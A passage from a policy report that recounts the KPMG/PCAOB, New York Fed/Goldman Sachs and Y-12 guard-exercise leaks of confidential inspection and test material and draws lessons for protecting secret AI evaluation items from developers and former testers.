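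A KPMG partner's objection exposed the scheme. The 2017 list was more useful than the 2016 list because the audits were still in progress, so staff could change the work itself. When Sweet asked what to do with it, Middendorf replied that the information was "too good not to use". Whittle told Sweet to warn certain partners discreetly. One of them suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information, and her concerns reached KPMG's leadership, which told the PCAOB and began an investigation. KPMG had not yet changed the relevant workpapers.

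Sweet and Holder then tried to hide the source. According to the SEC's charges, they agreed to say that the symbols had come in the post with no return address, and Holder deleted her texts with Wada before handing over her phone. Sweet testified that he burned some of the evidence on his backyard barbecue.

KPMG could have stopped the scheme a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KPMG Audit Leader Sanctioned Over Inspections Scandal* (2022) reports the PCAOB's finding that Scott Marcello, then head of auditing, learned of the leak in 2016 and failed to take appropriate action. Marcello settled without admitting or denying the finding. The partner who objected in 2017 had less power than Marcello, but her report ended the scheme. AI developers' staff need a safe way to report suspected leaks, ideally to the testing body as well as to their own managers.

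### Penalties for the firm and the people involved

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019. It also had to review its ethics controls, hire an independent consultant to check them, and give all its audit staff at least 12 hours of ethics training a year. Its chief executive had to certify to the SEC that the firm had made the required changes.

Part of the penalty was for cheating on KPMG's own training exams. Auditors shared answers, and some lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web link. A few passed with less than 25% of answers correct. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), some of the exams covered training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures.

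The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) announced that Sweet had agreed to be barred from practising before the SEC as an accountant. The SEC imposed the same bar on Whittle in *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021). In April 2022 the PCAOB censured Marcello and fined him $100,000, its first such penalty for failing to supervise staff (PCAOB, 2022).

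The criminal cases at first looked like a strong deterrent. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury convicted both men of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. By that October, judges had sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight months, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019).

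None of the six still has a conviction in the case.

### Why the convictions did not last

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The prosecution therefore depended on whether a list of planned inspections was the PCAOB's property. The trial judge thought it could be, because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making it.

In 2020 the Supreme Court took a narrower view of property in *Kelly v. United States*, a case about New Jersey officials who had closed lanes leading to a bridge. The Court distinguished a government's property from its power to regulate. It also held that wasted staff time counts only if taking it was an object of the fraud.

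The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied this to secrets in *United States v. Blaszczak* in December 2022. The defendants had obtained confidential information about planned rules from the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The court held that the information was not property under the wire fraud law. Akin Gump's *Blaszczak II* explains that the Justice Department had already agreed, arguing that government information is typically property only if it has economic value to the agency.

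In July 2023 prosecutors conceded that the same reasoning applied to the PCAOB's lists. They said in a motion, filed with the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, that the information had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The court sent the case back for dismissal on December 5, as King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reported.

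The four people who pleaded guilty, Holder, Sweet, Whittle and Britt, also had their convictions thrown out. Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge vacated Holder's convictions in March 2024, after she had served her eight months. Middendorf and Wada had been free on bail during their appeals.

A conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC could have stood, because that charge did not depend on property, but the jury had acquitted Middendorf and Wada of it. Holder had pleaded guilty to it, but the judge vacated that conviction too, because he thought it unfair to leave her worse off than defendants who had gone to trial. Prosecutors can still bring this charge in other cases, though the acquittals suggest it is hard to prove.

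*Blaszczak* also weakens the charge of stealing government property, which prosecutors might use against someone who leaked a government AI test. The defendants had been convicted of that crime, but Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Opines on Scope of Supreme Court's Kelly Precedent* reports that the government agreed that the information was not a "thing of value" under that law either. The law probably would not cover a remembered pass mark.

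Test items are a harder case, because developers pay well for similar tasks. A defendant could reply that the items have no economic value to a government body, which writes them to measure models and doesn't sell them. That argument would be weaker for items written by a private test maker. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property, and a company like Scale could argue the same about questions it is paid to write. A leak from a contractor might therefore be easier to prosecute as fraud than a leak from the government body that commissioned the test.

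The ruling does not affect the Espionage Act, which covers the classified benchmark and does not require prosecutors to show that information is property. But it leaves criminal law a poor deterrent to leaks of unclassified government tests. Holder went to prison, which may still worry some potential leakers, though a well-advised tester would know how her case ended.

The professional penalties held up better. Accountants need the SEC's permission to practise before it, and KPMG must be registered with the PCAOB to audit listed companies, so the regulators could bar them from that work. AI researchers need no licence, and neither AISI nor the US centre can fine a developer for using leaked test items. A testing body would have to write penalties into its contracts with developers before it tests their models.

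### How the PCAOB's controls failed

The PCAOB had several protections, and the SEC's orders and trial testimony show how the three inspectors got past each one.

| Control | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Ethics rules against disclosing or profiting from confidential information, which still applied after staff left | All three had certified that they were complying |
| Separate inspection teams for different firms | Wada could open KPMG's files after he had moved to another firm's team |
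| A warning in the database about civil and criminal penalties | Wada opened the list anyway |
| Recusal, in which staff who want a job at a firm stop working on it | Holder recused herself two weeks after sending Sweet a document, and leaked again three weeks later |
| Secrecy of the list until the PCAOB notified the firm | The people who knew the list passed it on |

The PCAOB's ethics rules were in effect its NDA. Sweet testified that he had avoided a direct "yes" at his first lunch because he knew it would break them. The rules made him hesitate, but he still gave in to a boss who controlled his pay. An NDA with a testing body binds only the employee, even though the new employer has the most to gain from a leak. A testing body could also ask developers to sign an agreement not to seek or use its confidential material.

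Weak compartmentalization did more damage. The PCAOB assigned inspectors to particular firms but apparently did not limit their database access to those firms' files. If Wada had lost access to KPMG's files when he changed teams, he would have had to ask a colleague for the list, and the colleague might have wondered why. Removing access takes little effort and works even on someone who has already decided to break the rules.

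It would not have stopped Sweet, who needed at least some of the KPMG files for his work. The PCAOB could have made it harder for him to copy them to a personal drive, or reviewed his downloads once he resigned. He would still have remembered some of what he read, but perhaps not all of it. When Britt asked him about 2015 inspections, Sweet could not recall the last three banks without his notes.

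Holder's recusal came too late because she decided when to declare her interest. She had told Sweet before he left that she would love to join KPMG, and he began promoting her to Whittle on his first day there. A rule that takes effect when someone applies for a job misses the weeks when they are making themselves attractive to the employer. How well the rule works also depends on the employer's conduct. Whittle had asked Sweet for a list of PCAOB staff worth recruiting, and Sweet estimated that this recruiting led to ten or more hires. He testified that one candidate sent him a résumé and then went easy on KPMG in an inspection.

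The PCAOB's ethics code bars people who leave from practising before the board on matters they worked on, and makes them wait a year before doing so on anything else. It sets no waiting period for taking a new job. Like the main US law on former officials, these rules restrict contact with the old employer but leave people free to advise the new one in private.

Some board members were also relaxed about confidentiality. POGO describes private meetings in which Jay Hanson, then a PCAOB board member, helped KPMG's leaders prepare for formal meetings with the full board. Middendorf testified that KPMG received draft agendas this way. Hanson recalled using a personal copy of a draft agenda at one meeting and denied breaking the ethics code. POGO found no suggestion that this was criminal, and an agenda is much less sensitive than an inspection list. But it is harder to persuade junior staff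 that confidentiality rules are strict if senior people treat them as flexible.

### New limits on access and jobs

The PCAOB has published little about how it changed access to its data. *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions*, issued when prosecutors announced the charges in January 2018, said the PCAOB had "reviewed and reinforced" its safeguards as soon as it learned of the leak. The PCAOB also promised a further review of its information technology, security and ethics controls. The statement doesn't specify whether inspectors lost access to files on firms they no longer inspected.

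In summer 2017, the PCAOB imposed a one-year ban on senior staff seeking jobs at firms they inspect (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*). By January 2018, the PCAOB's new chairman was reviewing the ban.

The dates of the leaks give a rough idea of what such a ban could have done. If Sweet and Holder had each had to wait a year after leaving before joining KPMG, Sweet would have arrived in April 2016 and Holder that August. By April, the 2015 list was useless and Wada's March phone call had already taken place. Neither would have been at KPMG to receive the 2016 list, though they could have passed it on from outside. But both could have been there by January 2017, and Wada could have leaked that year's list as he did.

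A waiting period therefore protects the information a leaver already has, because that information loses value over time. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day and would become less valuable as the PCAOB changed its staff and priorities. A waiting period does much less to stop friends who stay behind from passing on new information.

A KPMG spokesperson told POGO that the firm no longer recruits directly from its regulators or directly hires anyone who worked on KPMG matters for a regulator. AI developers could adopt the second restriction more easily than the first. Anthropic, for example, could still hire from AISI but exclude people who had recently tested Anthropic's models.

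### Does hiring inspectors improve audits?

People often move between the PCAOB and the large firms. POGO used LinkedIn profiles in November 2019 to identify more than 340 PCAOB employees, out of a budgeted staff of 838, who had worked for one of the four largest firms. It also found more than 160 people at those firms who had worked for the PCAOB. Half of the current employees who had moved directly in either direction had a gap of two months or less between the jobs.

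Most former PCAOB staff who join audit firms have never been accused of leaking. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that firms hired more of them after bad inspection reports, and that firms with more such hires later had fewer deficiencies. They found no significant link between this hiring and better audits. They concluded that former inspectors know how to perform and document an audit to satisfy PCAOB reviewers, which doesn't necessarily make a client's accounts more reliable.

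An early version of the study, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, identified 104 people who had moved from inspection jobs to senior positions at the 11 largest firms, and collected data on 2,361 inspections. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection, instead of about 9, hired roughly one more former inspector over the next 18 months. Firms typically hired only one in that time.

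The researchers also looked for signs of leaks. A firm that received a stolen list should improve in the year it hires the inspector, but learning better methods should take longer. Improvements tended to appear the following year, which fits the second explanation. The researchers then examined hires from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules but does not inspect audits. These hires were not linked to better inspection results, so the PCAOB staff seem to have brought something specific to inspections.

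The timing suggests that the typical hire does not leak inspection plans, but it does not rule out leaks. KPMG hired Sweet and Holder in 2015, and its results improved in 2016 with the help of a new list from Wada. In the data, that improvement would look the same as one that came from an inspector teaching the firm better methods.

Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024) were more positive about such hiring in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* They found that clients of firms with more former PCAOB staff had to correct their published accounts less often. Among clients with a high risk of misstatements, those firms also gave more accurate opinions on internal controls, and the clients' reported profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. In George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve quality audits* (2024), Maex suggests that one reason is that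 inspectors see the methods of many firms, while a partner who has spent a whole career at one firm may know only that firm's methods.

The two studies used different measures of quality, which may explain much of their disagreement. If former inspectors mainly help with risky clients, an average across all clients could easily hide the effect. Neither study can prove that the hires caused the improvements, because a firm under regulatory pressure will probably make other changes at the same time. The evidence that hiring former inspectors improves inspection results is stronger than the evidence that it improves audits, but former inspectors may do more than teach firms how to pass.

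A developer that hires former testers could also end up with safer models, models that are only better at passing tests, or some of both. In auditing, researchers could distinguish between these because companies' later corrections provided evidence from outside the inspections. The closest equivalent for AI models is probably a record of misuse and accidents after release. A testing body would need to collect such a record to study how its former staff affect the developers that hire them.

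Maex argues for tighter rules on staff exchanges instead of a ban, and points to an SEC programme that takes in experienced accountants for a limited period on fixed terms. An AI testing body could use such terms to agree with visiting experts which test material they may see and what work they may do afterwards, before they learn any secrets or receive a job offer.

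## The New York Fed leak to Goldman Sachs, and how well cooling-off periods work

In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner, obtained about 35 confidential documents from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and used some of them in his new job at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed is one of the US central bank's twelve regional Reserve Banks, and its examiners inspect banks. Bansal was under a one-year cooling-off restriction at the time, but he got the documents from a friend who still worked at the New York Fed.

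### An examiner joins his old bank's adviser

Bansal worked at the New York Fed from 2007 until March 2014 and was lead examiner for a mid-sized bank that official documents call Bank A. According to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*, the New York Fed forced him to resign for taking his work BlackBerry overseas without permission and falsifying records to hide it. Goldman apparently didn't know about this when it hired him.

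Bank A was a client of Goldman, which advised banks on mergers and on satisfying their regulators. Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who had worked for a bank regulator, was the lead banker for Bank A. CFO, a business magazine, reported that New York State's financial regulator later found that Goldman had hired Bansal largely for his regulatory experience and knowledge.

When Bansal left the New York Fed, he signed a form that barred him for a year from accepting pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of Bank A or its parent company. Goldman received a copy. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), written by an administrative law judge in the case against Jiampietro, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Goldman's outside lawyers concluded that the form only kept Bansal from dealing directly with Bank A, and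 that he could work on its affairs inside Goldman. On his first day, July 21, Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about the bank. *CFO* reported that Bansal had told his supervisors he wasn't allowed to advise the bank.

The lawyers' reading is hard to reconcile with the federal rule behind the form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) defines a consultant as someone who "works directly on matters for, or on behalf of" a bank, and a person can do that without meeting the client. The lawyers' reading had some basis, because the rule bans pay from the examined bank and Goldman paid Bansal. The state regulator still treated his work on Bank A as a violation. A testing body could avoid this dispute by barring a former tester from any work on a named developer's models, whoever pays for it.

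### What the friend sent

The friend, Jason Gross, had once worked under Bansal. Gross sent confidential documents to Bansal's personal email address on about 20 occasions, according to the state regulator, and Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account. Newsday dates the leaks to between July and September 2014, so Gross was sending documents roughly twice a week.

The most useful document for comparison with AI tests was a draft framework for examining how banks manage risk across their whole business, the equivalent of a blueprint for an AI test. It included a list of material to request from a bank, a work programme for examiners and a way to assess their findings. The Federal Reserve had tried it in pilot examinations but had not published it.

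Bansal had used the framework himself when examining Bank A, so he must have remembered much of it, but he still wanted the text. According to the charges against Jiampietro, published with the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist* against Goldman, Bansal asked a former colleague for it and had it three days after starting his new job. People who leave may remember a document too vaguely to use it, but still know exactly what to ask a friend for.

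On August 18 Bansal emailed parts of the framework to Jiampietro, called it "highly confidential" and asked him not to distribute it. Jiampietro replied that he would read it and wouldn't distribute it. Three days later Goldman gave a presentation to another bank, Bank B, that contained passages copied or paraphrased from the framework. The Federal Reserve's lawyers said the same material appeared in at least four other client presentations, though at least one of those came before the email. Because Goldman advised several banks, the material reached banks that Bansal had never examined.

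Another leak did not involve a document. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating, called CAMELS after the six things it covers, one of which is the quality of management. Bank A was waiting for its new rating before seeking approval for a merger. On September 23, Bansal had dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed and then emailed Jiampietro that the management rating would not improve, a day before regulators were due to tell the bank.

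Phone records show that Bansal and Jiampietro spoke from 10:40 to 10:50 that night. Within a minute Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they spoke for 61 minutes. He denied passing on the rating in that call, but the judge did not find his denial credible. The next day he shared the rating with colleagues at Goldman.

The leak came to light three days after the dinner, when Bansal emailed another confidential document to several colleagues during a conference call. A Goldman partner recognised what it was and told the compliance department. Jiampietro then told investigators that Bansal had also given him paper documents, which were in a large pile on his desk and which he said he had never read. Goldman fired both men on October 3. As at KPMG, the leak ended because someone at the firm benefiting from it objected, and no control at the regulator is known to have caught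 it first.

### Penalties for the two friends, the boss and the bank

| | Criminal case | Action by regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour; two years' probation, 300 hours of community service, $5,000 fine | Permanent ban from banking |
| Gross | Guilty plea to the same charge; no prison | Ban from insured banks, as part of the plea agreement |
| Jiampietro | None | Permanent ban from banking, by consent, in 2022 |
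| Goldman Sachs | None | $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve |

Both friends pleaded guilty in November 2015 (Federal Reserve Board, 2015). Prosecutors wanted Bansal to go to prison, according to Wealth Professional's *Banker sentenced over Fed leak*. The judge thought Bansal's lost career and online disgrace would deter others, and said the crime had caused no harm. The Associated Press' *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case* also quotes the judge on the motive, an "obvious effort by Bansal to please supervisors at Goldman Sachs". A new employee at an AI developer could feel the same pressure even if nobody asked for a secret.

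The charge was theft of government property, which prosecutors might find harder to bring since the *Blaszczak* ruling.

Goldman settled with New York State in October 2015, paying $50 million and admitting that it had failed to supervise Bansal. Courthouse News reported that for three years Goldman could not accept new consulting work that required the state regulator to authorise the release of confidential information. The restriction applied to the part of the business that had used the documents, though it was narrower than a ban on advising banks.

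The Federal Reserve Board (2016) added a $36.3 million penalty the following August. Its order required Goldman to monitor staff email for confidential supervisory information (bank regulators' non-public examination reports and related records). Goldman also had to train the relevant staff every year and block their access to the documents it already held. A testing body could write similar terms into its contracts with developers that would apply if a leak is found.

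The case against Jiampietro took almost six years. The Federal Reserve wanted to ban him from banking and fine him $337,500. In December 2021 the judge found that he had committed misconduct over the draft framework and the rating, but left it for a hearing to decide whether he had been dishonest or reckless enough to be banned. The most serious allegation, that he had asked Bansal to get the documents, was still in dispute. The hearing never took place because he accepted the ban in April 2022, without admitting or denying the allegations (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

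Jiampietro said that nobody at Goldman had taught him what confidential supervisory information was. The state regulator also criticised the lack of training. But in his 2013 performance review, he had been told to be careful not to "email around regulatory orders" and pushed to focus on work that brought in more revenue.

Jiampietro also argued that the Federal Reserve's confidentiality rule didn't apply to stolen information, because it covers information "made available" under the Federal Reserve's procedures. The judge rejected this because the rule forbids "any person in possession" of the information from using or disclosing it without permission. Unlike an NDA, the rule therefore also binds a leaver's new boss, and the Federal Reserve could enforce it because it supervises Goldman's parent company. No AI testing body has a similar rule for unclassified test items.

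### Why the restriction did not stop the leak

If Goldman had kept Bansal away from everything to do with Bank A until early 2015, he would have had less reason to ask about its rating, and Jiampietro would have had less reason to discuss it with him. That would probably have prevented some of the leaks. But the draft framework was useful for advising any bank, and the restriction did not limit his work for Bank B.

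A stricter rule could have kept Bansal out of Goldman altogether for a year. By then the September rating would no longer have been news. But the framework might still have been unpublished, and Gross could have sent it, or its replacement, in March 2015 instead of July 2014. As in the KPMG case, a waiting period would not have ended the new hire's contact with a friend who still worked at the regulator.

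The New York Fed (2014) said that all employees with access to confidential supervisory information had to agree to safeguard it, so Gross's leak broke a promise as well as the law. The New York Fed might have stopped him with a technical control, such as blocking attachments to personal email addresses or flagging staff who open files on a bank outside their current work. It isn't public which of the leaked files Gross needed for his job. Neither control would have prevented the conversation at dinner.

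An AI testing body should therefore pay attention to the staff who stay when a colleague leaves. If a test writer leaves for a developer, the testing body can tell the writer's close colleagues which subjects are now off limits, check who has been opening the item bank, and stop using the items that the writer and those colleagues have all seen.

### The one-year rule for bank examiners

Bansal's restriction came from a law that Congress passed in 2004, now section 1820(k) of title 12 of the US Code. It applies to anyone who was a bank's "senior examiner" for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For one year after leaving, that person may not knowingly accept pay from the bank or a company that controls it. Violators face a ban of up to five years from the industry, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The chair of the Federal Reserve can waive the restriction for its examiners.

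Few examiners count as senior. To qualify, they must have continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining the bank, spend a substantial part of their work on it, and deal routinely with the bank's staff. When regulators wrote the rule, they explained that other examiners were unlikely to develop the kind of relationship with a bank that the restriction was meant to address. An expert who helped design the examination but rarely met any bankers could therefore take a job at a bank the day after leaving the regulator.

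In November 2016, three months after penalising Goldman, the Federal Reserve Board (2016) announced that it would extend the restriction from about 100 examiners to about 250, adding deputies, risk officers and the leaders of supervisory teams. The change did not address cases like Bansal's, because the old rule already covered him and no rule about departing staff could cover Gross.

A less prominent part of the same announcement addressed the problem more directly. It barred Reserve Bank staff from discussing official business with a former officer for a year after the officer left. (Former officers also could not represent anyone before the Federal Reserve during that year.) Existing rules forbade Gross's emails, but this one is easier to enforce, because an investigator only has to show that the two people discussed official business, not that what they said was confidential. It may well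 have covered Bansal, whose last title at the New York Fed was senior supervisory officer. A testing body could easily adopt a similar rule, but it would need an exception for authorised meetings, because testers and developers sometimes have good reasons to talk, for instance about a weakness in a model's safeguards.

Reserve Banks found the wider definition of a senior examiner hard to apply. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020) describes an internal review in which three of the twelve Reserve Banks did not appear to have considered whether any of their staff were team leaders. Another Reserve Bank had designated every member of a supervisory team as senior to avoid risk.

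The Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021) replaced the 2016 guidance with more exact criteria. For the restriction to apply, an examiner must now be expected to spend more than 70% of their time on one bank for at least two consecutive months. Examiners who lead work on several unrelated banks at once are exempt, as are those who work on one bank without leading. In the programme for the largest banks, the restriction applies only to the head of each supervisory team and their deputy. These criteria are easier to apply than the old wording, but they would suit AI testing poorly, because someone may write secret items for tests of every developer's models without leading anyone.

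None of the four Reserve Banks the inspector general visited reported that a senior examiner had left in 2017 or 2018 for a bank they were barred from joining. The senior examiners interviewed understood the penalties and saw them as a deterrent. This is mildly encouraging, but the evidence covers few people over two years, and the inspector general didn't examine how Reserve Banks check where people work after they leave.

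The Federal Reserve also checks the work of any examiner, senior or not, who takes a job at a bank they examined in the previous year. The Reserve Bank must review their work on that bank, normally within 60 days, to see whether they went easy on a future employer. Three of the four Reserve Banks did these reviews in 2017 and 2018 and found no compromised work. At one Reserve Bank, the procedure assigned the review to the examiner's own former manager, who might be reluctant to find a problem they had missed. The 2021 guidance requires reviewers who were independent of the examination.

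AI testing bodies could adopt this almost unchanged. When a tester leaves to join a developer, a colleague could re-mark a sample of the answers the tester graded from that developer's models. The review might catch a favour like the one Cynthia Holder is said to have done for KPMG before she joined it, but it would not detect a leak.

### The two-year rule for aviation inspectors

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a longer cooling-off period that forbids much less. It followed a scandal in which a major airline flew 46 Boeing 737s on almost 60,000 flights without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA office overseeing the airline had become too close to it, and recommended a cooling-off period.

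The FAA's *Restrictions on Operators Employing Former Flight Standards Service Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2011) set the cooling-off period at two years, to match an existing policy that kept new inspectors from overseeing their former airline for two years. Congress put the restriction into law in 2012 and extended it in 2020 to aircraft manufacturers and the FAA staff who certify their products. The current version, *Prohibitions and exemption* in the U.S. Code, bars a company from having a former inspector represent it before the FAA if that person was responsible for inspecting the company in the previous two years. Representing the company includes any written or spoken communication with the FAA on its behalf, even about something the inspector never worked on.

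| | Bank examiners | Aviation inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year | Two years |
| Who is covered | Senior examiners with lead responsibility for one bank | Inspectors and certification staff responsible for inspecting the company, and their supervisors |
| What is barred | Any paid job at that bank or its parent | Representing the company to the FAA |
| What is still allowed | Jobs at other banks and at advisers, within limits | Other jobs at the same company |
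| Whom the ban addresses | The former examiner | The company |

A former inspector can therefore join the airline immediately as a pilot, mechanic or training instructor. The FAA saw no need to forbid such jobs as long as the person didn't represent the airline. But an instructor who spent last year inspecting the airline is well placed to teach its staff what inspectors look for. Goldman's lawyers had read Bansal's restriction in much the same way, as a limit on whom he could speak to, but the harm came from what he did inside Goldman.

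The FAA counted former inspectors' knowledge as a benefit. In its analysis, it said that someone who had inspected an airline would know more about the FAA's processes, and about the airline itself, than other candidates. It expected airlines to lose only a little of this benefit under the rule, because they could still hire inspectors who had overseen other airlines.

That is reasonable for aviation, where much of an inspection checks whether an airline meets published requirements, and the public gains if it does. An AI testing body that relies on secret items has more to lose. Still, the aviation rule puts the duty on the company, which is worth copying because a company is easier to find and fine than a former employee.

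The FAA expected its rule to affect few people. In the year it studied, 148 inspectors outside headquarters left the agency, and 125 of them retired or resigned. The rule would have covered only those who then represented an airline they had overseen. The FAA received five public comments on its proposal, none from an airline, so the rule probably places little burden on airlines.

### Do regulators do favours before they leave?

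Cooling-off periods are meant partly to keep officials from pleasing a future employer while still in office. Economists can study this behavior better than leaks, because official decisions leave records. The results differ by profession.

Some of the clearest evidence that officials favour possible future employers comes from patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US patent office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. The patents granted this way were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

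*The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) followed the careers of US state insurance commissioners and found that 38% went to work in the insurance industry. While in office, those commissioners carried out fewer financial examinations of insurers than other commissioners did.

Lawyers at the SEC mostly behaved differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to have been tougher while at the agency, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. Some of the results for lawyers based in Washington pointed the other way.

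Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) reached a similar conclusion about banking in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, which traced careers through a large collection of public CVs. They found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, we would expect fewer to leave at those times. The pattern fits better with the idea that strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable. But the study compares staff flows across states and years, so it could easily miss an individual examiner who did a favour for one bank.

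These findings can be reconciled if officials' decisions depend on how much their future employer gains from them. A company gains directly when an examiner grants its patent. A law firm gains little from the SEC's past leniency towards another firm's client, but a lot from hiring a good litigator. AI testers face both incentives. Writing a hard, original test shows a skill that developers pay for, so the prospect of a job may improve the test. Grading a particular developer's model is more like deciding on its patent, so a testing body should expect favours there and have a second person grade the model too.

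### What the studies say about leaks and recruitment

None of these studies measures how much secret information people take with them when they leave. Researchers can observe who moved and what happened to the new employer, but not what the person said in meetings. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that US financial firms' share prices tended to rise when the firms announced that they had hired a former regulator, and that measures of the firms' risk fell in the quarter after the person started. This suggests that the new employees brought useful expertise in managing risk. A former regulator who knew which numbers examiners would check could also make some measures of risk look better, but this would be harder to do with measures based on share prices, which also fell.

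The studies of former PCAOB staff also can't easily separate general skill from inside knowledge. Bansal's case would barely show up in such data, because he spent under eleven weeks at Goldman and the banks that benefited from the leaked framework were Goldman's clients, not Goldman itself.

There is more evidence on whether restrictions discourage people from taking public jobs. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared American states with and without limits on the later jobs of the officials who regulate electricity and other utilities. Commissioners in states with limits were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not be the whole cause.

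*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2024), by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, compares states that restricted lobbying by former legislators at different times. After a state did so, fewer new candidates ran for its legislature and sitting members were less likely to leave. Politicians have different job prospects from engineers, but if a limit on lobbying discourages candidates, a ban on a researcher's most obvious next job should discourage at least some applicants to a testing body, particularly those who plan to stay only two years.

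Federal pay records provide the most direct evidence of how officials respond to a cooling-off rule. For most senior US officials, the one-year ban on lobbying their old department applies only if their basic salary is above a set threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found an unusual number of salaries just below it. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, the paper estimated that 32% of regulators held their pay down to avoid the ban, giving up about 5% of their potential salary. These officials also issued fewer rules, and less costly ones.

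That is a large response to a rule that only restricts contact with the government. A ban on taking a job at all would presumably give people a stronger reason to avoid being covered. If a testing body applied a ban only above a certain grade, some of its best test writers might turn down promotion, and the ban would miss people who know the test items. A ban based on which secret material a person has opened would be harder to avoid, since anyone who avoided it by declining access would also have nothing to leak.

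## The nuclear site guards who saw their security test in advance

In June 2003, two supervisors of the guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched computer simulations of four mock attacks the day before the guards had to repel them. Both supervisors worked for Wackenhut, the security company whose guards were being tested. This leak did not require anyone to change jobs, whereas the leaks to KPMG and Goldman Sachs depended on people who had left a regulator and friends who still worked there.

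### The mock attacks of June 2003

Y-12 makes parts for every warhead in the US nuclear arsenal and stores bomb-grade uranium. The plant tests its guards with live exercises in which they defend against an attacking team, wearing sensors that register simulated gunshots. An exercise costs $50,000 to $85,000, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The plant therefore simulates attacks on a computer and stages only some of them live.

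On June 26 it staged four. The guards had decisively lost two of them in the simulations, but on the day they won all four. The site's federal manager suspected a leak, began an inquiry and then asked the Energy Department's inspector general for help.

The manager knew the guards' surprising win needed explaining because he had a prediction to compare it with. The win didn't prove cheating, since the guards might have been better than the computer model assumed. The PCAOB seems to have had no prediction to compare with KPMG's inspection results when they improved. Before running a secret test, an AI testing body could, with little effort, predict the AI model's score from its results on other tests, then investigate if the real score is far from the prediction.

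### What the supervisors learned

The department's rules allowed only people who needed to know a scenario to see it. The two supervisors were going to take part as defenders, and it isn't public who let them watch.

The order of the attacks was also secret, but the simulations made that secret much less useful. Richardson (2004) testified to Congress for the inspector general's office that certain events showed which scenario was under way. So defenders who knew the simulations could tell at the start which target the attackers were heading for. A model trained on leaked test items has the same advantage.

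The order apparently leaked too. Guards told the inspectors that after the first attack, word of the remaining targets spread among the lower ranks.

Both supervisors said that what they had seen didn't affect their actions or what they told others. The inspector general didn't try to prove otherwise, but still concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them. An AI testing body could sensibly apply the same standard and throw out a result because someone had improper access, without having to show that they used it.

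### Wackenhut's response

Jean Burleson, a senior vice president at Wackenhut's government business, called the findings "old news" and said there was "nothing wrong with what occurred". In the Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, Burleson said the two supervisors were filling in for two absent colleagues, who had gone over the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. This makes a deliberate plot less likely, but it also means more people saw the scenarios, and saw them earlier, than the inspector general's finding suggests.

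Burleson also said that nobody would have raised the issue if the guards had lost. That is probably true, because a leak that only turned a bad defeat into a narrow one would not have made the site manager suspicious.

The company had money at stake. Y-12 rated its work "outstanding" for the period through July 2003 and paid it $2.2 million in award fees. The inspector general asked officials to take the leak into account when they next set the fee.

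### What guards said about earlier tests

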